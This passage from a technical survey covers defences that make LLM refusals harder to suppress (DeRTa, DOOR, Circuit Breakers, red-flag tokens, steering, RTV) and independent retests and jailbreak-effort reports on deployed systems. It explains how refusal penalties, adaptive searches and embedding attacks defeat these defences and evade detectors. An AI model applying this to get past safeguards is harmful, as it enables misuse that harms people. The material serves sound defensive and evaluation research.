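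None of these tests used a trigger search with a refusal penalty. DeepRefusal is the most relevant defence against penalties on hidden states. A trigger can hardly suppress the original refusal direction more thoroughly than deleting it from every layer does, and the trained Llama models withstood the deletion. But an attacker could recompute the direction on the trained model, as IRIS would if someone ran it on the defended weights. Removing a recomputed direction still worked on more than a third of requests to Llama 2. A trigger might not achieve the same effect, since triggers have generally been weaker than direct edits to the hidden states.

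Penalties on refusal phrases raise a different problem for DAT, because its model nearly always refuses in the same words. DSN's list of phrases is always incomplete for an ordinary model, but here one phrase would cover nearly all of the refusals. The attacker would still have to make the target opening likely, and DAT's away term makes that very hard for openings used in training. ASD's varied refusals would be harder to list, but its harmful answers kept much more of their original probability. It is hard to predict from these properties which of the two would better withstand a refusal penalty. A fair test would choose the refusal phrases, the refusal direction and the target opening afresh for each defended model, because training has changed all three.

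## Other ways of training refusals that are harder to suppress

Several other defences do not need adversarial training's repeated search for attacks. They teach a model to refuse later in its reply, vary or replace the wording of refusals, or alter the hidden states that lead to a harmful answer. A refusal penalty can only suppress a signal that the attacker knows how to measure, so each of these changes might remove that signal or only move it elsewhere.

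### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues proposed a direct remedy for refusals that act only at the start of a reply. A recovery example consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Training minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta\big(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x,\; y_{\text{harm},\le k}\big),$$

with $k$ chosen at random for each example. The harmful tokens serve only as context. The loss does not cover them, so the model practises turning back without practising the harmful opening.

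Three later papers retested the idea as a baseline for their own methods. It worked well when the attacker forced the model to begin a harmful answer, but less consistently against other attacks. The most critical paper, *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-70B with recovery examples and compared it with a version trained on ordinary refusals. AutoDAN's success rate was 36% with recovery examples, down from 74% with ordinary refusals, but CodeAttack's was 88%, compared with 86%.

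### A move to refusal at every position

Yuan and colleagues argue that one change of course per example is too little practice. They first counted where refusals occur when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is under attack. Of 480 refusals, 478 came within the first five tokens. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), keeps the recovery examples and adds a second term:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\big(\text{sorry} \mid x,\; y_{\text{harm},<t}\big).$$

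Here $T$ is the length of the harmful answer. At each position, the model learns to switch to a refusal by writing "sorry" instead of the next harmful token, so a 300-token answer trains this switch at 300 positions. Refusing late also lets the model use information that the request alone may not contain. In CodeAttack, for example, the harmful question only becomes clear as the model completes the program.

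The team trained on 3,000 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer, alongside 60,000 ordinary examples. They tested the two terms separately on Llama-3-70B and judged the replies by hand. They also devised CompletingAttack, which removes the chat format and presents the request as text to continue.

| Training | CodeAttack | PAIR | AutoDAN | CompletingAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
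| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 95.0% |
| Recovery examples | 88.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 25.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% |
| Both (DeRTa) | 21.5% | 24.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the second term. DPO with the same safe and harmful answers left CodeAttack's success rate at 87.5%, so exposure to harmful text alone does not explain the improvement.

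A late refusal is of little use if the model has already revealed harmful steps. Models trained with DeRTa usually stop before that point. When Yuan and colleagues counted any response containing a harmful step as a successful attack, the average success rate over six attacks rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%.

They tested optimised triggers only on their two smaller models because the search takes a lot of compute. GCG's success rate fell from 32% to 2% on Llama-3-8B and from 50% to 16% on Mistral-7B. The search used GCG's ordinary loss, with no penalty for saying "sorry". In a separate adaptive test, they forced replies to begin with an apology followed by a promise to answer anyway. The model stayed safe on every request, but they caution that this does not rule out other adaptive attacks.

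The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful. On XSTest, over-refusal rose from 18.8% to 64.0%, even though the average score for mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended helpfulness barely changed (81.9 to 81.4). Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data brought over-refusal down to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. The reduction in over-refusal may be smaller in practice, because the test used the remaining XSTest prompts.

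### Giving refusal tokens more weight

DPO's poor showing against CodeAttack fits an analysis by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*. DPO trains on the gap between two replies. Let $\rho_s$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the safe reply, and $\rho_h$ the same factor for the harmful one. In their analysis, the strength of each further update is proportional to

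$$\frac{\rho_h^{\beta}}{\rho_s^{\beta}+\rho_h^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, 0.5 in their experiments. This starts at one half. If the harmful reply becomes 10,000 times less likely and the refusal stays exactly as likely as before, the strength drops to about 1%. Training has then nearly stopped, and the model is no more inclined to refuse. The lost probability may have gone to some third kind of reply, which could also be harmful.

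Their method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), separates the two aims. It trains on recovery examples, whose pull towards refusal does not depend on the harmful reply, and adds a term that makes the harmful reply less likely:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+\rho_h^{\beta}\big).$$

This term cannot fall below zero, and it flattens as the harmful reply becomes rare. Plain away terms like the one in DAT have no lower bound. When Zhao, Cai and colleagues tried an unbounded version, it damaged the models' general abilities.

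Weighted DOOR (W-DOOR) also gives some refusal tokens more influence than others. The weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t=\left(\frac{\pi^{*}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi^{*}$ is a model already trained for safety with DPO, and $\tau$ is 5. If DPO made a token 32 times more likely, that token gets a weight of 2. In practice, the large weights fall on words that turn a reply around, such as "cannot" after a harmful opening. The weights are noisy, but changing the formula made little difference to the results.

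The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last row is for Circuit Breakers, which works on hidden states. HellaSwag tests common sense.

| Training | GCG | AutoDAN | Forced opening | Multi-turn | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30.7% | 19.8% | 54.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| Recovery examples | 14.3% | 13.6% | 7.1% | 51.1% | 56.4% |
| DPO with recovery examples | 13.3% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
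| DOOR | 9.3% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| W-DOOR | 9.3% | 8.8% | 3.4% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Circuit Breakers | 4.5% | 0.0% | 33.8% | 21.3% | 57.4% |

The GCG column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhao, Cai and colleagues optimised the triggers on the original model and reused them on every defended one. The first row therefore measures a direct attack and the other rows measure a transfer attack, and triggers often transfer badly between Llama models even without a defence. An attacker with the defended model's weights would search for new triggers. The comparison between defences is fairer, since all were tested with the same triggers. DOOR beats plain recovery examples by 5 points in that comparison. The extra weights add nothing against GCG and help mainly against forced openings and conversations that approach the harmful request gradually.

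It is hard to tell how much W-DOOR increases over-refusal. W-DOOR refused 44.0% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 40.9% for the original model. The paper describes its 350 test prompts as safe, but XSTest contains only 250 safe prompts, so these rates probably include some correct refusals.

### Whether gradients explain shallow refusals

The methods described so far treat the early position of refusals as a fault in the training data. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute it to how language models learn. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction, and that the training signal weakens later in the reply. If so, safety training would leave later positions incompletely trained whatever data it used.

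Their measurements show where training changed the model but do not establish this cause. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it has no separate "late" weights that training could miss. A simpler explanation is that the later tokens of an ordinary refusal leave little to correct. Training corrects a token in proportion to how far its probability is from 1, and once a reply has begun "I cannot", even a base model tends to continue the refusal. If so, the data matter a great deal, because a recovery example puts an unlikely refusal token deep in the reply and creates a strong gradient there.

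Bach and colleagues look for unfinished regions by finding "base-favoured tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. They found more of these after harmful requests than after harmless ones (about 45 versus 30 at the start of the reply, and 35 versus 25 later on). Most were punctuation and formatting. Any two models that differ at all will have some such tokens, because each model's probabilities add up to 1. The comparison also paired Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the base model of the newer Llama 3.1, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with safety.

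An intervention on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives better support for the practical idea. As the model wrote, the intervention lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This cut the success rate of forced four-token openings from 47.5% to 0.2%. Pushing the model further from its base version was enough to protect it from this attack, whatever had kept the two close together.

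Running two models at once is expensive, so they built the same push into the weights. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose token scores are

$$1.2\, z_{\text{chat}} - 0.2\, z_{\text{base}},$$

which extends the change that earlier training made by a fifth. A further penalty shrinks the scores of the 100 most base-favoured tokens.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's success rate fell from 51.0% to 0.4%. With Qi and colleagues' recovery examples it fell to 1.6%, and the reported spread of ±3.6 points is larger than the difference between the two methods. Results against forced openings varied widely across models. The success rate fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama 2 and from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen 2.5. Scores on five tests of general ability changed by at most a little over one point. Bach and colleagues report no measure of over-refusal, which is a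 serious omission given DeRTa's results.

### Varying how refusals begin

Recovery training changes where a refusal can start. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied what happens when refusals start with different words. For the first token $r$ of a refusal, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the last hidden state is

$$g = W(p-e_r),$$

where $p$ is the model's vector of token probabilities, $e_r$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $W$ holds an output vector for each token. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", every example pushes the hidden state towards the same output vector. That could explain why a single direction comes to control refusal.

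To measure how concentrated such pushes are, Labunets uses the stable rank. For a matrix with one row per example, this is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 when all rows point the same way and grows as they spread out. For the matrix of first tokens, it is simply

$$\frac{1}{\max_k f_k},$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that begin with token $k$. One opening for everything gives 1, and sixteen equally common openings give 16. In the trained model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, the hidden states behind refusals had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

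In the main experiment, Labunets fine-tuned this model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions in every run, but varied how many different tokens the refusals began with (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16). Labunets stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions, then removed the refusal direction. Models trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank and kept more of their refusals. This is reasonable evidence that variety caused the difference, although the runs also needed different numbers of training steps.

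This test favoured the attacker by taking the direction from the same prompts that were attacked, but it removed only one direction. Removing several might undo the benefit. The study did not use optimised triggers or measure over-refusal, and Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

The result is still relevant to training methods that make a model's refusals less varied. DAT left a Qwen model with one stock reply to nearly every harmful request. If the result extends to larger models, that uniformity may also make refusal easier to remove from the hidden states.

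### Replacing the refusal

A model could also signal harm without refusing. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, add a token that has no other use and train the model to produce it whenever its reply is harmful or about to become so. For a harmful answer with the flag inserted at position $i$, the main term of the loss is

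$$-\sum_{j=k}^{i}\log\pi_\theta\big(\text{flag}\mid x,\;y_{\text{harm},<j}\big),$$

where $k$ is the earliest position at which the flag should appear. This has the same form as DeRTa's second term, with the flag in place of "sorry". Two KL terms keep everything else as it was, one for the text after the flag and one for ordinary conversations. The model may therefore go on to write the harmful answer, and the operator's software has to withhold it.

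This requires a much smaller change than turning a harmful answer into a refusal, which should help preserve the model's abilities. The operator can also adjust how readily the flag appears. In the tests, a defence counted as successful if the model refused or the flag's probability passed a threshold of 0.1% or 1%, depending on the model. Thresholds that low make the false-alarm rate as important as the detection rate, and Xhonneux and colleagues matched their 159 harmful prompts with 159 harmless ones to measure both.

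They report that the flag still detects harm when attackers force the opening of a reply, resample replies, remove the refusal direction or optimise the input embeddings. The embedding attack does not produce a trigger made of real tokens. The defence assumes that users cannot see the flag or its probability. It does not protect open models, because their users can read the flagged answer anyway.

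OpenAI's safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), moves further from refusal. Ordinary safety fine-tuning teaches a model which requests to answer and which to refuse. Safe-completion training instead rewards each reply by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it does not help. For a question with both legitimate and harmful uses, the best reply is often a general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details.

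OpenAI reports that this made replies more helpful and the remaining unsafe replies less severe, particularly for such dual-use questions. The comparison used requests with benign, ambiguous or malicious intent, so it is not evidence of how the method handles optimised triggers. Unlike DeRTa, the method aims to reduce over-refusal. Its main risk is that a partial answer reveals more than the judge noticed.

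### Changing hidden states

Circuit Breakers leaves the refusal alone and attacks the harmful answer's internal basis. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They compare the hidden states $h_\theta$ of the model in training with those of a frozen copy, $h_0$. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\cos(h_0(y_{\text{harm}}),\,h_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}))\big)\;+\;\lVert h_0(b)-h_\theta(b)\rVert,$$

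where $b$ is ordinary text. On harmful text, the loss falls until the new hidden states are at right angles to the old ones. On ordinary text, it keeps them where they were. A model trained this way tends to break down into nonsense when it starts a harmful answer, and it can do so at any point in the reply.

In the original tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% and the success rate of forced openings from 84.9% to 3.3%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. GCG tested the defence directly against optimised triggers, but IRIS later did much better than GCG against the same defence.

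In the retest by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, the results matched the earlier ones for GCG but not for forced openings, which succeeded 33.8% of the time. The sources of the requests may partly explain this. Their GCG and AutoDAN prompts came from HarmBench, and the released Circuit Breakers model had trained on requests in HarmBench's style, but the forced openings used a different collection. Training had also included XSTest prompts as examples on which the model should stay unchanged, so its refusal rate on XSTest is weak evidence about over-refusal in general.

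Steering changes a model's hidden states while it runs and needs no new training. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features that promote refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and then amplified them. They report that this made the model more resistant to single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks but worsened its performance across tests of general ability, including on harmless questions unrelated to refusal.

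Removing the refusal direction, by contrast, had almost no effect on the other capabilities of Arditi and colleagues' models. The two results are compatible because removing a signal mainly affects prompts on which it was active, while amplifying it everywhere also disturbs prompts on which it was not. A defender might limit the damage by steering only when a detector flags the prompt, as Bosco and Srinivasan did with Falcon-Mamba, but the protection then depends on the detector.

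### Interfering with the search

Defenders can also make triggers harder to find. TrapSuffix (February 2026) fine-tunes a model so that a search for a suffix tends either to fail or to end in suffixes the defender can recognise. It exploits the attacker's dependence on gradients.

A defence of this kind can succeed without removing any working triggers. Many image-classifier defences that made gradients uninformative failed once attackers changed their loss or search method. Adding a refusal penalty changes the loss, so traps that lie along the slope of the ordinary target loss may not lie along the slope of the combined one. An attacker could also avoid the defended model's gradients by searching on the original model and transferring the result, as IRIS did against Circuit Breakers.

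### What a refusal penalty would have to target

Of the trials above, only the IRIS attack on Circuit Breakers used a refusal penalty, so the discussion below of the other defences is analysis rather than a test result.

An attack on a model trained with recovery training, DeRTa or DOOR would have to penalise refusals across more of the reply. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of switching to a refusal at each token of a harmful answer. It would complete a 100-token answer only 0.6% of the time, even after a perfectly compliant opening. To succeed half the time, a trigger would have to reduce the chance of a refusal at each token to below 0.7%. IRIS measures the refusal direction only at the end of the prompt, before such a refusal arises, so it would also need to measure later hidden states.

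ATLA's penalty is closer to what an attacker would need against a DeRTa model, because its later terms penalise breaking off after starting to comply. The attacker would have to penalise "sorry" instead of "I", and the terms would still cover only positions within the target. In DeRTa's tests, 22.3% of replies contained a refusal token after the 30th position, beyond the end of many targets. A longer target takes more compute to optimise and fixes more of the answer's wording in advance.

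Varied openings would make lists of phrases less complete and a single direction less useful. The natural response is to penalise several directions at once,

$$R=\sum_{j}\sum_{h}(\hat r_j^{\top}h)^2,$$

with one $\hat r_j$ for each direction. Whether that helps depends on whether the remaining directions can each still produce a refusal, which the stable rank does not measure.

A warning token would be the easiest target for an attacker who could see its probability, because the attacker would need to penalise only one known token instead of a list. The defence therefore depends on keeping that probability hidden. A trigger found on another model would not have been optimised to suppress the warning token, although it might do so by accident if both models represent harm in a similar way.

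A refusal penalty is less useful against safe completions and Circuit Breakers because their outputs contain no refusal to suppress. Safe completions train the model to answer safely in general terms, and Circuit Breakers make it break down into nonsense. An attacker would need a loss that measures harmful detail to get past safe completions, and such detail has no fixed wording. An attacker who has a copy of the original model could counter the disruption from Circuit Breakers by rewarding hidden states that stay close to that model's.

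The operator can also steer the model by holding a refusal feature at a fixed high value. No trigger can then lower the feature at that layer, so an attacker would have to find one that weakens its effect in later layers. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware could switch the steering off.

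## Independent tests of the defences and reports from deployed systems

Most of the success rates reported for the defences above come from the defences' own designers, who chose the attacks and had little reason to keep improving an attack once it stopped working. Outsiders have since retested a few published defences, and other testers have tried to break the safeguards on commercial models.

### Why a failed attack can mislead

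An attack can fail on a defended model that is easy to break, sometimes because the gradients are misleading. GCG and continuous attacks both rely on the slope of the loss, so they get stuck if training has made the loss flat or very uneven near the points where searches usually begin. Inputs that produce harmful answers may still exist elsewhere.

With a fixed objective, the search may also optimise for the usual target opening after training has made it extremely unlikely, even if other openings are largely unaffected. A list of refusal phrases can go out of date in the same way.

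Tests with small search budgets can understate an attacker's chance of success because search results vary so much. Suppose that each search has a 2% chance of finding a working trigger for a request. A test with one search per request will report a success rate of about 2%, but an attacker will succeed 64% of the time with 50 independent searches and 98% of the time with 200.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences should be tested against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works, changes the attack to suit it, and has no artificial limit on resources. Computer security researchers have long assumed attackers like this. The paper also distinguishes a defence that takes a lot of computation to break from one that is secure. Breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has, whereas many attackers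 could break a defence that takes a day on a cluster of graphics cards.

A fair test also needs checks on the attack. For example, an attack with more access to a model should do at least as well as one with less. GCG failed this check on Circuit Breakers, because IRIS, which did not use the defended model's weights, succeeded far more often.

Even with such checks, the value of a negative result depends on how hard the testers tried.

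### Twelve defences retested

Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. They attacked each one with gradient searches, reinforcement learning, evolutionary searches or human testers, choosing whichever they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

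Ten of the 12 defences address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while working for someone else. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address harmful requests. RPO adds an optimised passage to the prompt to keep the model safe, but two different attacks succeeded against it on 96% and 98% of HarmBench requests. An attack based on reinforcement learning succeeded against Circuit Breakers on 100% of them.

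That attack had no refusal penalty, so an attacker can defeat Circuit Breakers without one. Its score included the HarmBench classifier's verdict, so the attacker may learn to fool the classifier, a risk similar to that of testing a refusal penalty with refusal matching. In a different test, the attacker did learn to raise its score by repeating a string. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases, so the 100% success rate is unlikely to be mostly classifier error.

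The prompt-injection results show that a fixed set of attacks can reveal little about a defence. The table compares a standard injection prompt with an adaptive search that could query the system up to 800 times per task. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and PromptGuard and PIGuard are separate models that try to detect injections.

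| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a 0% success rate there is not evidence that a defence works. The adaptive attack does show differences. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness, but Spotlighting lowered the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini by 28 points, which is a lot for 80 test cases. They expect a larger budget to overcome this and may be right, but the table does not show it.

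The human testers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 tasks that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Part of this gap arose because a success by any participant counted, whereas the search had only one run per task. Three people attempted all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two succeeded on fewer than the search did. The contest covered only prompt injection, so it is indirect evidence about how well people can get harmful answers from a model trained to refuse.

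Neither DAT nor ASD was among the 12 defences, so Nasr and colleagues' results do not test them directly, but the results are a strong reason to distrust the defenders' own tests. The 12 did include Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector also trained with a min-max objective, and the adaptive attack got past it in every case. Nasr and colleagues note that in research on images, training produced real robustness only when it optimised new attacks as the model changed, and only against the kinds of attack it included.

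### Circuit Breakers under a better search

The Circuit Breakers paper had also tested its defence against changes to the input embeddings. This attack is very powerful because the attacker can choose any vectors, including ones that match no real token. Earlier research on other kinds of model suggested that an unrestricted attack of this type should nearly always succeed, but the paper reported success rates of only 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3.

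Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the search was at fault. They changed how it updated the embeddings and where it started, without tuning either change, and the rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7% with no extra computation. When they also sampled up to 20 replies per request during the search, the rate reached 100% on both models.

Counting an attack as successful if the judge flags any of 20 replies raises the chance of a false positive. Schwinn and Geisler read a sample of 20 replies and found one false positive, but other replies to the same request were harmful. They also found three false negatives among 20 replies that the judge had classed as harmless. Better searching alone raised the success rate on Llama 3 from about 10% to over 50%, without the extra replies.

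The results for this defence now cover several kinds of access:

| Attack on Circuit Breakers | What the attacker controls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, original test | Text, using the defended model's weights | 2.5% |
| Embedding attack, original test | Embeddings | 9.6% |
| Best IRIS trigger | Text, using only the ordinary model's weights | 25% |
| Embedding attack, improved search | Embeddings | 51.7% |
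| Embedding attack, with more replies | Embeddings | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | Text, using the defended model's outputs and token probabilities | 100% |

All rows but the last are for Llama 3. The tests used different requests and numbers of attempts, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Embedding attacks are also unrealistic against a commercial service, whose users can send only text. Schwinn and Geisler present their attack mainly as a threat to open models and as a check on claims of unusually high robustness. It also succeeded on 100% of requests to three models without Circuit Breakers, so the defence failed to remove an existing weakness.

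### A detector based on the refusal direction

JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's hidden states. The JBShield paper reported a 0% success rate for GCG-based attacks on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack specifically to evade the detector, and it got past JBShield and produced harmful answers to 47 of 100 requests.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which relies on a side effect of suppressing refusal. Along the refusal direction in one of Llama 3's middle layers, harmless and harmful prompts fell on opposite sides of zero. Prompts with a trigger stayed close to zero, where ordinary prompts were rare, then moved back towards the harmful group in a later layer. The IRIS penalty is lowest at zero, so its triggers might produce a similar pattern, but Derya and Sunar did not test them.

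RTV measures the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. This gives each prompt a profile $f$ of 15 numbers. For a group of ordinary prompts with average profile $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance is

$$d=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a profile is relative to the normal spread of the group. With a single measurement, if the group averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a prompt at 0.1 would have a distance of 4. RTV computes the distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. It is not designed to catch plain harmful requests, which the model's own refusals should handle.

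With its threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 triggers that had been used against JBShield. At 1%, it caught 133 (81%). A commercial service would probably find it hard to accept a filter that wrongly flagged one ordinary prompt in 20, so the result at 1% may be more relevant in practice.

RTV did worse than JBShield on several older attacks. It detected 88% of ordinary GCG prompts (JBShield detected 98%), 72% of AutoDAN prompts (JBShield 97%) and 58% of PAIR prompts (JBShield 77%). JBShield had an advantage because it used examples of each attack type to set its detector, while RTV used none.

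Derya and Sunar also designed two attacks on RTV that used full knowledge of the detector. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests. They report that it took 13 times as much work as the attack on JBShield, but most of the searches ran close to their limit of 600 steps. The ratio therefore mainly reflects how long they let failing searches run, and does not measure how much work a successful attack would take.

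RTV's designers attribute the low rate to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking harmless to the detector. But the model answers ordinary harmless prompts, which also satisfy the detector, so the two aims do not always conflict. The difficulty of achieving both may come partly from the losses the designers chose. RTV looks promising on this evidence, but only its designers have attacked it, and only on one model.

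### Refusal penalties and harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. Model immunisation changes the weights before release so that such fine-tuning will have little effect. It typically uses a min-max objective like that of adversarial training, with simulated harmful fine-tuning as the inner attack.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested immunised models against attackers that differed from the simulated one. Most of their experiments used image models. Changing the training data, the learning rate or the starting weights substantially weakened the protection, and sometimes removed it. New wording in the training prompts weakened the protection even when the model had been immunised with five prompts instead of one to prepare for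 such changes.

They also tested one method, CLAMP, on three language models with about 1.5 to 2 billion parameters. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the immunised models gave harmful answers to 0.6–4.8% of test requests. When the attacker added an optimised suffix to the requests in the fine-tuning data, the rate rose to 59.8–82.3%. The attacker optimised the suffix using a target loss combined with a refusal penalty. This penalty has the same unlikelihood form as DSN's, but covers only the first token of the reply.

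Detailed results for one model suggest that the original protection was weaker than it appeared. The figures are harmful-answer rates after fine-tuning, and the 6% follows from the protection score that Li and colleagues report.

| Suffix in the fine-tuning data | Original model | Immunised model |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 6% | 1.2% |
| Best random suffix | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Optimised suffix | 57.8% | 59.8% |

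Without a suffix, fine-tuning barely worked even on the original model, so the immunised model's 1.2% reflects a weak attack. Immunisation made no useful difference once the attack was strong enough to work on the original model.

The random suffixes are a good control for the effect of adding extra tokens, because Li and colleagues ranked the same number of candidates with the same loss. The comparison cannot show how much the refusal penalty contributed, because it does not separate the penalty from the target loss. It still shows that the idea is useful outside attacks on a fixed model, since the suffix here helps produce training data that changes the weights.

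### How much effort deployed systems take to break

Tests of commercial models usually measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests by a government team working with several leading developers. The team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

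An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of a system released six months later, roughly a 40-fold increase. The first attack used a publicly known technique, but the second required a new one. The AI Security Institute found much less progress for other kinds of misuse and for some other developers' models.

More capable models were not reliably better protected. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

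When the Institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyber misuse, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI supplied, including in conversations where the model acted over several turns. OpenAI updated its safeguards after this jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version.

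Measuring an attack by the time experts spent on it also leaves out the computation it used. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the same team used an automated program to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed model that had refused a dangerous request, until the model answered. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

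FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measures effort in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, including prompts that suppress refusals. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The results are from mid-July 2026.

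| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Protection against known techniques varied widely in these results, and newer versions were not always safer. Experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas.

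The zeros are harder to interpret, because a thousand randomly chosen combinations all failing is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues estimate that the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate some 300,000 would still work. They also excluded every attack that adapts to the model's replies or uses its gradients, including GCG.

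This exclusion can matter because a model can resist a large collection of fixed attacks and still fail against people who adapt to it. FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5, although the Institute's experts had found one in six hours. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between, and the two teams used different requests and criteria.

### Why developers add classifiers

With refusal training, the same model must both help users and decide when not to help. Developers increasingly add classifiers, separate models that check the user's input, the reply or both, and can block the exchange. The AI Security Institute links recent progress against biological misuse to these added layers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to new safety training and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

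A classifier helps because a trigger that turns off refusal in the chat model does not necessarily affect a different model. A successful attack may even be easier for an output classifier to detect, since the reply now contains harmful text. Classifiers can also read the chat model's hidden states, which often still represent a request as harmful after the model has stopped refusing. Developers can update a classifier for a new attack without retraining the chat model and risking its other abilities.

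Suppose 20% of an attacker's prompts get past the model's refusals and a classifier misses 5% of the resulting answers. If the two failures are independent, only 1% of prompts get past both layers, so an attacker with 1,000 prompts would have 10 that work instead of 200. That is a useful reduction, but an attacker needs only one working prompt. The attacker can also search directly for prompts that defeat both layers, and the failures are then no longer independent.

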